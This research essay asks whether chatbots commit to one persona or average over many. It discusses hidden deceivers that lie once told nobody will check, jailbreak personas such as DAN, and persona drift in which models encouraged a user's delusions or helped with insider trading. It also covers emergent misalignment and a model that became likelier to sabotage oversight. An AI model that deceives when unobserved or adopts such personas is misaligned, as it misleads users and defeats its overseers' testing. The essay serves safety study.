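If the model draws one hypothesis per conversation and follows it, a chatbot's character varies between conversations but stays constant within each. Averaging over hypotheses produces the same pattern in text that the model writes alone at a temperature of one, but a user's words can push the model toward a different character partway through. Averaging also allows a late reversal, in which a character who seemed careful turns out to have been pretending (the "Waluigi effect"). A blended persona is the same in every conversation, and its early answers don't help predict its later ones.

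### A test with two answers

An experimenter can check for a lasting character by asking the same two questions in many separate conversations. The result to look at is the correlation between getting the first question right and getting the second right. In the example of the careful and careless characters, each answer is correct with probability 0.78 and both are correct with probability 0.666. The correlation is therefore

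(0.6660 − 0.78²) / (0.78 × 0.22) = 0.0576 / 0.1716 = 0.336

under both one-draw sampling and averaging. For a blended persona it is zero. A hundred conversations are enough to tell these apart, because a blended persona would produce a correlation above 0.2 only about 2% of the time.

The correlation between the first answer and the twentieth is also 0.336, since the same character produces both. If the model conditioned only on its latest answer, the correlation between neighboring answers would be the same, but it would fall to 0.113 for answers two apart and 0.038 for answers three apart. Comparing distant answers therefore shows whether a character lasts.

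The questions have to be the same in every conversation. If some conversations had two easy questions and others two hard ones, even a blended persona would show a correlation. The two right answers should also be different words from each other, or a habit of repeating "yes" could look like a character trait.

At a temperature of one, this test cannot distinguish sampling one hypothesis from averaging over many. Lowering the temperature or replacing the first answer with a wrong one can distinguish them.

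| | Correlation at temperature 1 | Correlation at temperature 0.5 | Chance of a correct second answer after a supplied wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, made before the first answer | 0.336 | 0.76 | 0.780 |
| Averaging | 0.336 | 0.48 | 0.518 |
| Blended persona | 0 | 0 | 0.780 |

### When the first answer is supplied

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran a closely related test on 22 open models. The models answered yes-or-no questions in the role of a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong supplied the first answer and measured how changing it from "no" to "yes" affected the answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is mainly a hobby.

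Changing that one word shifted the probability of a second "yes" by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the small Qwen3-0.6B. In the two-character example, the same shift is 0.854 − 0.518 = 0.336. Neither a respondent drawn before the first answer nor a blended one would react to the change, and the models had no hidden reasoning in which to store a draw, so the result counts against both descriptions of these models.

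It is not good evidence for accurate averaging, though. Among real people, a "yes" to one question can make a "yes" to another more or less likely, depending on the questions, so models that average over similar respondents should mostly show the same direction for each pair. But a first "yes" made a second one more likely for 12% of the question pairs in one model and for all of them in another. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the instructions described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

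Armstrong also found one direction in each network's activity, shared across topics, that accounted for most of the effect. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect. This suggests that the first answer changes the model's general leaning toward or against "yes" more than any detailed estimate of who is answering. Armstrong cautions that answers a model generates itself may have a different effect from inserted ones.

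In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the case of the careful and careless characters. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors.

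The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, became less accurate as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues describe this as drift toward "a personality that makes errors". Averaging predicts this drift, because errors in the history are evidence of a careless speaker. If the model had instead sampled a careful character at the start, that character would have stayed careful.

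Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and a model that works out each step afresh depends little on predicting how reliable the speaker is. This is a simpler explanation than commitment to a careful character.

Imitating a consistent speaker can also lead a model to defend a mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models had the knowledge to correct themselves, but people usually defend an answer they have just given, and a model imitating them would tend to do the same. Programmers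 also repeat their mistakes. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that an error in the existing code made the same type of error 7 to 200 times more likely in the model's continuation.

Mistakes in a prompt may lead to new ones partly because the model copies them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. The errors in the new attempts were similar in structure to those in the failed ones. If a model had only inferred that the speaker was careless, its mistakes should be more varied.

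The effect of an error also depends on the model, and the error can come from the user. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares which problems models solve with and without mistakes in the conversation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73 after two mistakes in the assistant's earlier replies and 0.70 after one by the user, so the model still tended to solve the same problems. For GPT-4.1, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.22, so its success on a problem without the mistakes was a weak predictor of its success with them.

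### Drift away from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, tracks changes of character in a model's internal activity. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 types of character, from editors to ghosts, and recorded the average activity for each. Each model's axis runs from the average of these characters to its default Assistant.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They moved steadily away from it when users confided emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI. In one conversation, Qwen gradually began to encourage a user who believed they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried.

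Steady drift is hard to explain if the model samples one character at the start of each conversation and keeps it. The average position over a hundred conversations should then have stayed about the same, unless a character's internal activity also changes with the topic. An ideal averaging model's forecasts don't drift on average when it writes alone, so on that view the users' messages must cause the drift.

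The researchers checked this by predicting the model's position from the latest user message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. This doesn't quite follow, because most messages in a coding conversation are about coding. If the topic fixed the character at the start, any single message would still predict the model's position, but not its small movements. A better test would put the same message at the end of several different conversations.

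One of their case studies gives more direct evidence. A user told Qwen to play a broker who helps people with insider trading, and it did. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, the model's activity returned to the Assistant's normal range, and in half of the repeated runs it then refused to help with a fake passport. If Qwen had drawn the broker once and kept it, it would have gone on helping. An averaging model could change in this way if it allowed for a speaker who drops a role, or if the later questions suited the Assistant much better than the broker.

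In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) measured how quickly a model's expectations adapt. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read each answer under instructions to be a helpful assistant. At first its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the matching role, but the gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. If the model had been committed to the Assistant persona, the gap would have persisted. The result fits averaging, which G. proposes as a speculative explanation, although a model that only picked up the style of recent words would also adapt.

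*The Assistant Axis* also tests a method for preventing drift, called activation capping. Whenever the model's activity along the axis falls below a threshold, the method adds just enough to bring it back. The threshold was close to the Assistant's typical value, and capping covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Capping also prevented the harmful replies in replays of the drifting conversations.

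Capping shows that the axis affects behavior, but a position on it is ambiguous. At the halfway point, a model might be giving equal weight to the Assistant and a mystic, or it might be playing one slightly mystical assistant. An experimenter could use the correlation test to distinguish these cases by holding the activity at that point, generating many conversations, and checking whether each one develops a distinct character.

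### Keeping an assigned persona

Companies and researchers also use models to imitate patients, students and other people, and these characters often change when they shouldn't. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, mention simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of counseling. They used a language model as a judge to score three kinds of consistency:

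- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of replies that fit the assigned persona.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of replies that contradict none of the speaker's earlier ones.
- **Q&A consistency** measures whether the conversation so far supports the same answers to questions about the persona as the original description does.

A model can play a stable character that is not the one it was assigned. In casual conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, yet over a third of its replies did not fit its assigned character. Either view can explain this. A model that samples one hypothesis could draw the wrong character and keep it, and a model that averages over many could treat its own early departures from the description as evidence about the speaker.

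Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fitted the persona, and they report that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%. In their detailed results, the prompt-to-line score rose by 58.5% for casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. A percentage rise in this score differs from a percentage reduction in inconsistency. For example, a rise from 0.62 to 0.98 is a gain of 58%, but it removes about 95% of the inconsistency. The scores also stayed high in longer conversations.

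If the model averages over many characters, the training may have taught it to give the persona description more weight than the other speaker's words. The training could equally have made one character more likely from the start, so the gain in stability does not show which view is right. A simulated patient can also be too stable, since real patients sometimes improve. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may penalize justified changes.

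Variety between conversations is hard to interpret. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas and repeated each task five times. They scored the variety of the responses from 0 (all showed the same trait) to 1 (the traits were evenly split). When Llama 3.3 70B received only an occupation, its responses scored 0.05 for happiness and 0.74 for political views. At first sight, the model consistently portrayed a cheerful person but varied the person's politics.

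But Reusens and colleagues counted neutral responses as inconsistent, and many tasks gave the model little reason to mention politics. The score also combines responses from different runs and questions. A model that was firmly conservative in half of the runs and firmly liberal in the rest would get the same score as one that chose a side at random for each question. The correlation between answers in the same conversation would be high in the first case and zero in the second.

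### Telling a model what its persona believes

A model that averages over hypotheses should treat a description of the speaker as evidence. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, the April 2026 study that used documents about Qwen3's supposed false beliefs, shows that a model can accept such a description without acting on it. The study included eight test questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the fact itself.

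After training on the documents, the model attributed the belief to Qwen3, whichever assistant its instructions named. But it repeated the error itself only moderately often, mostly when told that it was Qwen3, and less when the error was dangerous. For example, it hardly ever said that eating laundry detergent pods is safe unless asked to role-play Qwen3. Some harmless beliefs were exceptions. The model hardly adopted one about hemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen3.

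When the researchers put up to 30,000 tokens of the same documents in the prompt instead, the model still reported that Qwen3 held the false belief, but its own answers about the fact stayed correct. Averaging fits this result if post-training made a truthful Assistant so probable that a user's documents barely change the odds, or if the model doesn't treat those documents as a reliable guide to its own behavior. A character sampled before the documents appeared would also be unaffected by them.

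The researchers suggest that safety training may teach models to resist adopting bad behavior from a prompt. They also admit that their set-up was crude, because a user sent a pile of documents about the model and then asked a closely related question. Descriptions of habits had more effect. Documents in the prompt claiming that Qwen3 refuses too many questions about China could change the model's behavior, but the change was about as large when the instructions called the model Claude, so it did not depend on the model identifying itself as Qwen3.

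Knowledge could also affect the model's behavior more than the description of the persona did. In the experiment with facts about 2025, the model declined 36% to 56% of the questions before training on those facts and far fewer afterwards, although the training also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in 2024. The researchers had expected the model to imitate its described persona much more closely, and they regard the study as a negative result. The findings are consistent with both a model that has settled on one Assistant and a model that averages over many similar ones.

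### Contradictions within one answer

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No", contradicting its own reasoning, and then took the answer back. This could be a sign that two hypotheses were influencing its output, or it could be a simple defect. *The Persona Selection Model* compares the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions, and suggests that the model may predict a "No" from the Assistant because such questions look like trick questions.

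The reversal would be very unlikely if the model were averaging over two speakers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a contrarian says "No" 90% of the time, a knowledgeable speaker who has just confirmed the sum says it 1% of the time, and the two start out equally likely. The model then gives "No" a probability of 0.455. Once the word appears, the probability that the speaker is the contrarian rises to 0.45 / 0.455, or 99%, so the next sentence should nearly always defend the answer. One-draw sampling explains the reversal no better.

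A simple defect is more likely. Post-training may have given the model a habit of starting such answers with "No", strong enough to override its reasoning for one word. We don't need a second character to explain the correction either, since developers train assistants to admit mistakes. Marks and colleagues also consider the case a failure of execution. They point out that models can be extremely consistent in other situations. For example, if someone starts the Assistant's reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model will often go on to help with a request it would normally refuse.

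Experimenters could test the explanation by asking the model to explain the sum before giving its verdict. A habit tied to the first word should then disappear, but a contrarian character should still reach the wrong verdict. Experimenters could also insert "No" at the start of answers to many questions and count how often the model defends it. If the model nearly always corrects the inserted word, the reversal is part of how the Assistant normally behaves, and only the first "No" needs explaining.

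## What each view implies for deception

Suppose a chatbot's text so far leaves two hypotheses about the speaker. Either he is honest and never lies (probability 0.99), or he is a deceiver (probability 0.01). The deceiver behaves exactly like the honest speaker until a cue appears, such as a message saying that nobody will check the work, and always lies after that.

Honest text before the cue is not evidence against the deceiver, because the honest speaker and the deceiver would write it with the same probability. If the deceiver starts with a weight of 1%, that weight is therefore still 1% after a thousand honest answers.

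The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose that after pretraining, 39.6% of the weight is on honest speakers, 0.4% on hidden deceivers and 60% on open liars. Post-training that favors honest answers but never includes the cue removes the open liars. The ratio of honest speakers to hidden deceivers stays at 99 to 1, so the hidden deceivers' share rises from 0.4% to 1%, even though no training example favored them over honest speakers.

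### One percent of cued conversations

At a temperature of one, both one-draw sampling and averaging lead to deception in 1% of the conversations that contain the cue. A developer who runs 300 cued tests has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 probability of seeing no deception. If a million users later supply the cue, the chatbot will deceive about 10,000 of them.

The two views predict different rates of deception at lower temperatures. At temperature zero, an averaging model always gives the likelier reply, which is the honest one, so it never deceives. A one-draw sampler that has drawn the deceiver replies as the deceiver would at any temperature, so 1% of cued conversations still turn deceptive. (The draw has to be random, for example because the model wrote its hidden reasoning at a higher temperature.) At temperature 0.5, the averaging model's rate is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 1 in 9,800, and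 the sampler's is still 1%. A developer who tests an averaging model at a low temperature and releases it at a temperature of one will therefore badly underestimate the risk.

A tester who can read the token probabilities has an easier job if the model averages. The lie then has a probability of 1% in every conversation that contains the cue, so a single test reveals it, provided the tester knows the cue and can recognize how the lie would begin. If the model draws a character, the lie's probability is 0% in 99% of those conversations and 100% in the rest, so the tester needs as many conversations as before.

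The views also differ on whether a lie is settled before its cue appears. Under one-draw sampling, the model plays a deceiver from the start in 1% of conversations and answers honestly until the cue. Under averaging, the deceiver has a weight of 1% in every conversation, so nothing before the cue distinguishes the conversations that will end in a lie. An investigator who catches a lie can check which happened with a forking test, which here means sampling 100 continuations from the cue. A model committed to the deceiver would lie in all of them, while an averaging model would lie in about one.

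### Deceptions with many steps

A model that averages over hypotheses can still produce a long deception, because the first deceptive step is evidence about the speaker and makes later ones more likely. If the model instead wrote as a blended persona who lies 1% of the time regardless of what he has already said, a ten-step deception would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

To make the example less extreme, suppose an honest speaker might take any one of the steps by mistake, with probability 0.001. The first step then has a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011. Once it is in the text, the deceiver's weight is 0.01 / 0.01099, or 91%, and after the second step it is 99.99%. The remaining steps are almost certain to follow. The probability of all ten is

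0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

so the full plan is about as likely as its first step. Under averaging, deleting that step from the text before the model continues returns the deceiver's weight to 1%. Leaving it there, even with a warning attached, leaves the evidence in place too.

### Deception as role-play

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot cannot literally lie, because it has no intentions of its own, but that it can play a character who lies. They use this idea to distinguish three kinds of false statement. First, a chatbot may make something up. Second, it may play a truthful character while its weights contain wrong or outdated information, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final names France as the champions. Third, it may play a deceptive character.

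They propose regenerating the answer many times to distinguish invented answers from falsehoods told in good faith. Invented answers should vary widely in meaning, whereas good-faith falsehoods should stay much the same. A deceiver's answers may also stay the same, but a deceiver has to adapt the lies to what each listener knows. In their example, someone maliciously prompts a base model to sell overpriced cars to gullible buyers. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the reverse. They expect the model to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the deception.

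The test works for the dealer because the prompt already gives him nearly all the weight. A deceiver with a weight of 1% is harder to classify. Under averaging, if an investigator regenerates the reply containing the deceiver's first lie, 99 of 100 new replies are honest, and the lie looks like a random invention. If the investigator regenerates a later lie with the first still in the text, the replies agree with one another and look like good faith or settled deception. A low temperature also reduces variation, which can make an invention look like a sincere mistake.

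The role-play account was about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the account holds after fine-tuning, when the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. They also warn against taking comfort from the account, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account could lose a user real money even if it is only playing a part.

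### The Waluigi effect

In early 2023, a more alarming idea about hidden characters spread online, called the *Waluigi effect* after Luigi's sinister counterpart in Nintendo's games. It holds that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Its proponents argue that this happens because rules tend to appear in texts near accounts of people breaking them, because reversing a character takes far less information than describing him in detail, and because stories that introduce a hero usually introduce a villain who is his opposite.

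The proponents also conjecture that conversations drift toward the hidden opposite and stay there. They argue that a polite character is always polite, while a rude character pretending to be polite is only sometimes polite. One rude reply therefore rules out the polite character, but no polite reply can rule out the pretender. They cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in published conversations from February 2023 turned from polite to hostile and stayed hostile.

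The asymmetry exists, but it does not produce a drift. Suppose the deceiver now has a 0.05 probability of slipping on each turn, even without a cue, and any slip reveals him with certainty. If the model writes alone and averages perfectly, the deceiver's weight changes as follows.

| Turns | Conversations in which he has slipped | His weight in the others | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
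| 10 | 0.40% | 0.60% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.006% | 1% |

Averaged across conversations, the probability of the deceiver stays at 1%, as the martingale property requires. In a few conversations the probability jumps to 100%, and in all the others it falls slightly with each turn that passes without a slip. The jump happens in at most 1% of conversations, however long they run.

The drift argument depends on every turn carrying the same independent risk. The risk starts at 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per turn, and if it stayed there, 63% of conversations would become deceptive within 2,000 turns. It would stay there only if the model learned nothing from good behavior.

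Real models may make nearly the same mistake. A turn without a slip lowers the deceiver's weight only from 1% to 0.95%, while a slip raises it to 100%. A network that tracks large changes but not small ones would keep the weight near 1%, and the figure of 63% would then apply. A model that has access to only its last ten turns would also never lower the weight below about 0.6%, so about 26% of its conversations would switch to the deceiver within 1,000 turns and 95% within 10,000.

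The result also doesn't cover text from users, because the model does not draw that text from its own forecast. Suppose a message is ten times as likely in a conversation with a deceiver as in one with an honest speaker. One such message raises the weight the model gives to the deceiver from 1% to 9%, and a second raises it to 50%. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot chooses messages to have this effect, for instance by telling it that the rebels have come to set it free.

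The claim that the villain stays once it appears is even weaker. It requires that good characters never seem bad, but fiction has many gruff heroes and double agents. Qwen also went back to refusing harmful requests after playing an insider-trading broker. The Bing conversations are poor evidence that the villain stays, because people are more likely to publish a conversation that went wrong than one that recovered.

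### Emergent misalignment

The deceiver's weight of 1% was an assumption. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious, show that a bad character can quickly become much more likely than that. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

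The rates of misaligned answers vary widely and are usually well below 100%. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the training examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples to have this effect.

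A partial rate is puzzling if training simply reweights an honest and a malicious speaker. If each bad answer were ten times as likely to come from the malicious speaker, two examples would raise his probability from 1% to about 50%, and 6,000 would leave the honest speaker with a probability of practically zero. But the examples also fit a third hypothesis, a speaker who gives bad advice about cars and is otherwise decent. He predicts the training data as well as the malicious speaker does, so adding more car examples doesn't change the odds between them. A rate of 40% might just reflect their odds before training.

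One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. At the end of training, though, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good health advice is evidence against a speaker who is malicious in general, but not against one who is bad only at code. For the same reason, a deceiver who waits for a cue survives training that doesn't include the cue.

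The rates alone do not show whether a model has several characters or one blended one. A 40% rate of bad answers could come from a malicious character that takes over in 40% of conversations, or from a single erratic character that answers badly 40% of the time. The two-question test for a lasting character would distinguish them, because both answers would be bad in 40% of conversations in the first case and 16% in the second. Some of the variation also comes from the questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

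Internal measurements suggest more than one kind of bad character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after training. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly control misalignment. The strongest, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm. Activating one of these features made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Each training set produced its own mixture of bad behaviors, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. So training on bad car advice does not produce the same bad character as training on insecure code. Still, several active features could reflect either a distribution over bad characters or one bad character with several traits.

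Written reasoning gives better evidence of separate characters. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, the model sometimes named the character it was playing in its reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a well-known jailbreak character. Once a model has written such a name, its answer can follow that character, as in one-draw sampling. This can explain only some of the bad answers, because the model did not always name a character.

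Other findings fit neither a set of coherent malicious characters nor a simple blend. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. A deceptive model would describe itself as aligned, but so would a model whose narrow training had changed its behavior without changing its self-description. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training damages the network's ability to tell personas apart. When misaligned models filled in questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers to the same question varied more from one run to the next. If training only reweighted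 intact characters, it is not obvious why the model would get worse at playing each one.

The persona explanation also has trouble with ordinary human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% by activating a single feature. But they found that training on text about a relevant subject was not enough to cause the effect, and that response structure or phrasing typical of a model plays an important role. If bad advice is evidence of a bad adviser, it should not matter much whether a human or a model phrased it. A defender could answer that text which sounds nothing like the Assistant is weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

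The most useful result for finding a deceiver with a small weight is that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the 44 questions but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

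### Asking a human when the hypotheses disagree

Sampling and averaging both let a deceiver with a weight of 1% speak 1% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that would ask a human instead. It imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a posterior over hypotheses about how that person acts. Before each action it follows these steps:

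1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the human to act.

Across the careful and careless characters, the lowest probability of a correct answer is 0.3 and the lowest probability of a wrong answer is 0.1. The learner therefore answers correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 10% of the time, and asks the human the remaining 60%. It updates its weights only on the human's choices, so its own actions never count as evidence.

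When the cue appears in the deception example, one hypothesis assigns zero probability to the truth and the other assigns zero probability to the lie. No action is possible under both, so the learner asks the human. An honest reply permanently rules out the deceptive hypothesis. The table compares the chance of a lie at the cue, including a case where the deceptive hypothesis is the leading one.

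| Method | Deceiver has 1% | Deceiver has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging or one draw, temperature 1 | 1% | 60% |
| Averaging, temperature 0 | 0% | 100% |
| One draw, temperature 0 | 1% | 60% |
| Asking when hypotheses disagree, α = 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the learner never drops the true hypothesis, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. With α = 0.001 and w = 0.99, this probability is about 99.9%. They also proved that the learner asks the human less and less often over time, and that events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge remain unlikely with the learner in charge. In a simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, the learner considered about half a million hypotheses. It asked the human about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which involved a request,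 and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantees require the true account of the human to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Someone also has to set α well below that account's prior weight without knowing that weight. The proven limit on questions is also extremely loose. For two possible actions and the numbers above, it allows the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to reach about 72 billion, although one question is enough.

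When Cohen presented the method to other AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Paul Christiano objected that it might need to ask far too many questions. He imagined 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 dangerous decisions. At one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophe and only the true one disagrees. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The learner always sees one hypothesis disagree with the others and cannot tell whether that one is true, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to one over the true hypothesis's weight, and that weight could be astronomically small.

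Cohen found this arrangement far-fetched, because ordinary observations would eliminate most false hypotheses early. Christiano replied that a competent deceiver predicts ordinary observations correctly and so is not eliminated. Vanessa Kosoy suggested limiting the questions by assuming a maximum total weight for malicious hypotheses. The learner could then act without asking whenever one answer leads by more than that maximum. If malicious hypotheses have at most 1% of the weight in total and the true one has at least 0.01%, the learner needs on the order of a hundred questions. Christiano agreed that this works for a human who always acts predictably, but thought malicious hypotheses might outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

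The dispute then depends on how plausible a deceiver is to begin with. Christiano had earlier described an extreme case, in which a predictor explains its data as a broadcast from intelligent beings who imitate human behavior until a well-timed "mistake" would serve them. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer that a simpler hypothesis is always available, in which the data come directly from whatever set of worlds those beings choose from, with no beings involved. They conclude that the deceptive version would get very little weight. This argument is weaker against a human-like deceiver than against elaborate outside schemers, since people who behave well only while someone is watching are common in the texts that models learn from.

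*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for reinforcement learning. It recommends replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As with the imitation learner, the system may take an action only if it is confident that the human might really take it.

Applying any of this to a language model is difficult because training produces one network, not a list of weighted hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a human when they disagree. The commenter evhub replied that networks from the same training process are likely to behave very similarly. If they all learned the same deceiver, they would give the same false answer, and the system would never ask the human.
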